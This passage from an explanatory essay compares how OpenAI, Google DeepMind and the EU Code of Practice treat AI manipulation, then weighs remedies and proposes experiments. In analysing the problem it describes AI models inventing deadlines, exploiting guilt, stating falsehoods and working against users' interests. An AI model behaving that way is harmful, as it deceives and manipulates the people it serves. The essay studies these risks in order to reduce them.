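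OpenAI has since returned manipulation to a list of risks, though not to its list of tracked capabilities. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The framework sets tiers of capability for the other three risks but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, after GPT-6 Astra came close to a critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI released a revised Model Spec in the autumn, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged similar to the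 old one in philosophy and practice.

Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, announced a capability threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests, which include human participants. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm can reasonably be expected as a result. Google measures the added harm against a world without generative AI, so a Google model could reach the threshold even if a rival's model were equally persuasive.

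Google also calls this threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderately strict security against theft of such a model, because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself in other ways. The threshold also has a measurement problem, because the tests by Akbulut and colleagues count everyone who changed their mind, whether the model used trickery or good arguments. An honest and very convincing model could therefore score high on "manipulation".

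Independent experts wrote the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which was finalised in July 2025, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). Developers who sign it must always assess four risks, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists harmful manipulation among them. Manipulation is included because the AI Act, as quoted by Emergo by UL, defines a systemic risk as one that comes from a model's "high-impact capabilities" and can spread widely, affecting public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Manipulating voters fits that definition much better than it would fit one based on the number of deaths.

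According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers must also consider a model's *affordances* (what its surroundings allow it to do). A persuasive model that cannot contact strangers is less worrying than the same model controlling a million social media accounts.

| Organisation | How it classifies manipulation | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A risk without capability tiers, outside the categories in its Preparedness Framework | Rules on behaviour and use, and monitoring after release |
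| Google | An exploratory capability threshold | Tests before release, and safeguards if a model reaches the threshold |
| EU Code of Practice | One of four risks that signatories must always assess | Further safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable |

The AI Act also bans some manipulative practices, but only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers cannot ethically cause significant harm in an experiment. Pre-release tests can therefore measure manipulative tactics and small changes in behaviour, but not the harm the ban addresses.

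### Which remedies fit

Rules of use work best against organised campaigns. A developer can forbid customers to run covert influence operations, look for groups of accounts that push the same message, and close those accounts. The strongest argument for OpenAI's preference for monitoring is that a single political message may look innocent until an investigator finds ten thousand like it. The rules don't stop a propagandist who uses a retrained open-weight model. They also do little to restrain the developer itself. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a developer could tilt a debate by deciding which positions its models will argue for.

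The same researchers cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive. A label that reveals the message's goal might be more useful, for example by telling a customer that a shop pays its assistant's operator to recommend one brand. That would remove the secrecy and give the customer a reason to check the advice, though researchers would have to test whether people did so.

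Training a model not to invent deadlines, exploit guilt or state falsehoods directly targets its propensity to manipulate. This can reduce process harm even if just as many people change their minds. It may not make the model less persuasive, since the version of Gemini that used far fewer manipulative tactics was about as effective on policy questions.

If models persuade mainly by supplying a lot of relevant information quickly, a developer that removed this skill would also remove much of what makes them useful. The closest alternative is the limit on speed and length, which reduced AI's persuasive effect by about 4 points. Applying it to every conversation would prevent the model from giving long explanations to users who want them. A developer could apply it only to political conversations, but would then need a classifier to recognize them, and users who wanted a thorough account of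 a policy still wouldn't get one.

Identity checks suit skills that few people need, such as exploit-writing, but almost everyone needs help with persuasive writing at some point, for example in a job application. Checking the businesses that build chatbots for the public would make more sense, since they write the chatbots' hidden instructions. But a check only confirms who a business is, and a verified company can still mislead its customers.

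### What would justify treating persuasion as a dangerous capability

Persuasion is a capability in the ordinary sense of the word, but there is no good evidence that the skill itself could substantially help someone cause severe harm, or that restricting it would prevent much of that harm.

One useful experiment would be to train a model to make only accurate claims and avoid manipulative tactics, then give it a goal that conflicts with the user's interests. If people still made choices they regretted after learning all the facts, rules about behaviour would not be enough. Current experiments come close to this but mostly measure agreement, which may be good or bad for the person.

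Field studies would help even more. They would need to follow people who were not paid to chat and measure whether the effect grows with repeated conversations and lasts until people vote or spend money. A large effect on real decisions would weaken the argument that limited attention protects the public.

The case for restricting access would also be stronger if the leading models became far more persuasive than models anyone can download. In the 2025 experiments, a small open-weight model with some extra training matched a leading model from the previous year, so an access check on the leading model would have achieved little. The case would also be stronger if AI beat expert persuaders even when limited to human speed and length, because that would suggest a skill beyond producing a lot of text quickly. Developers could then test new models for that skill before release, as they already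 do for exploit-writing.
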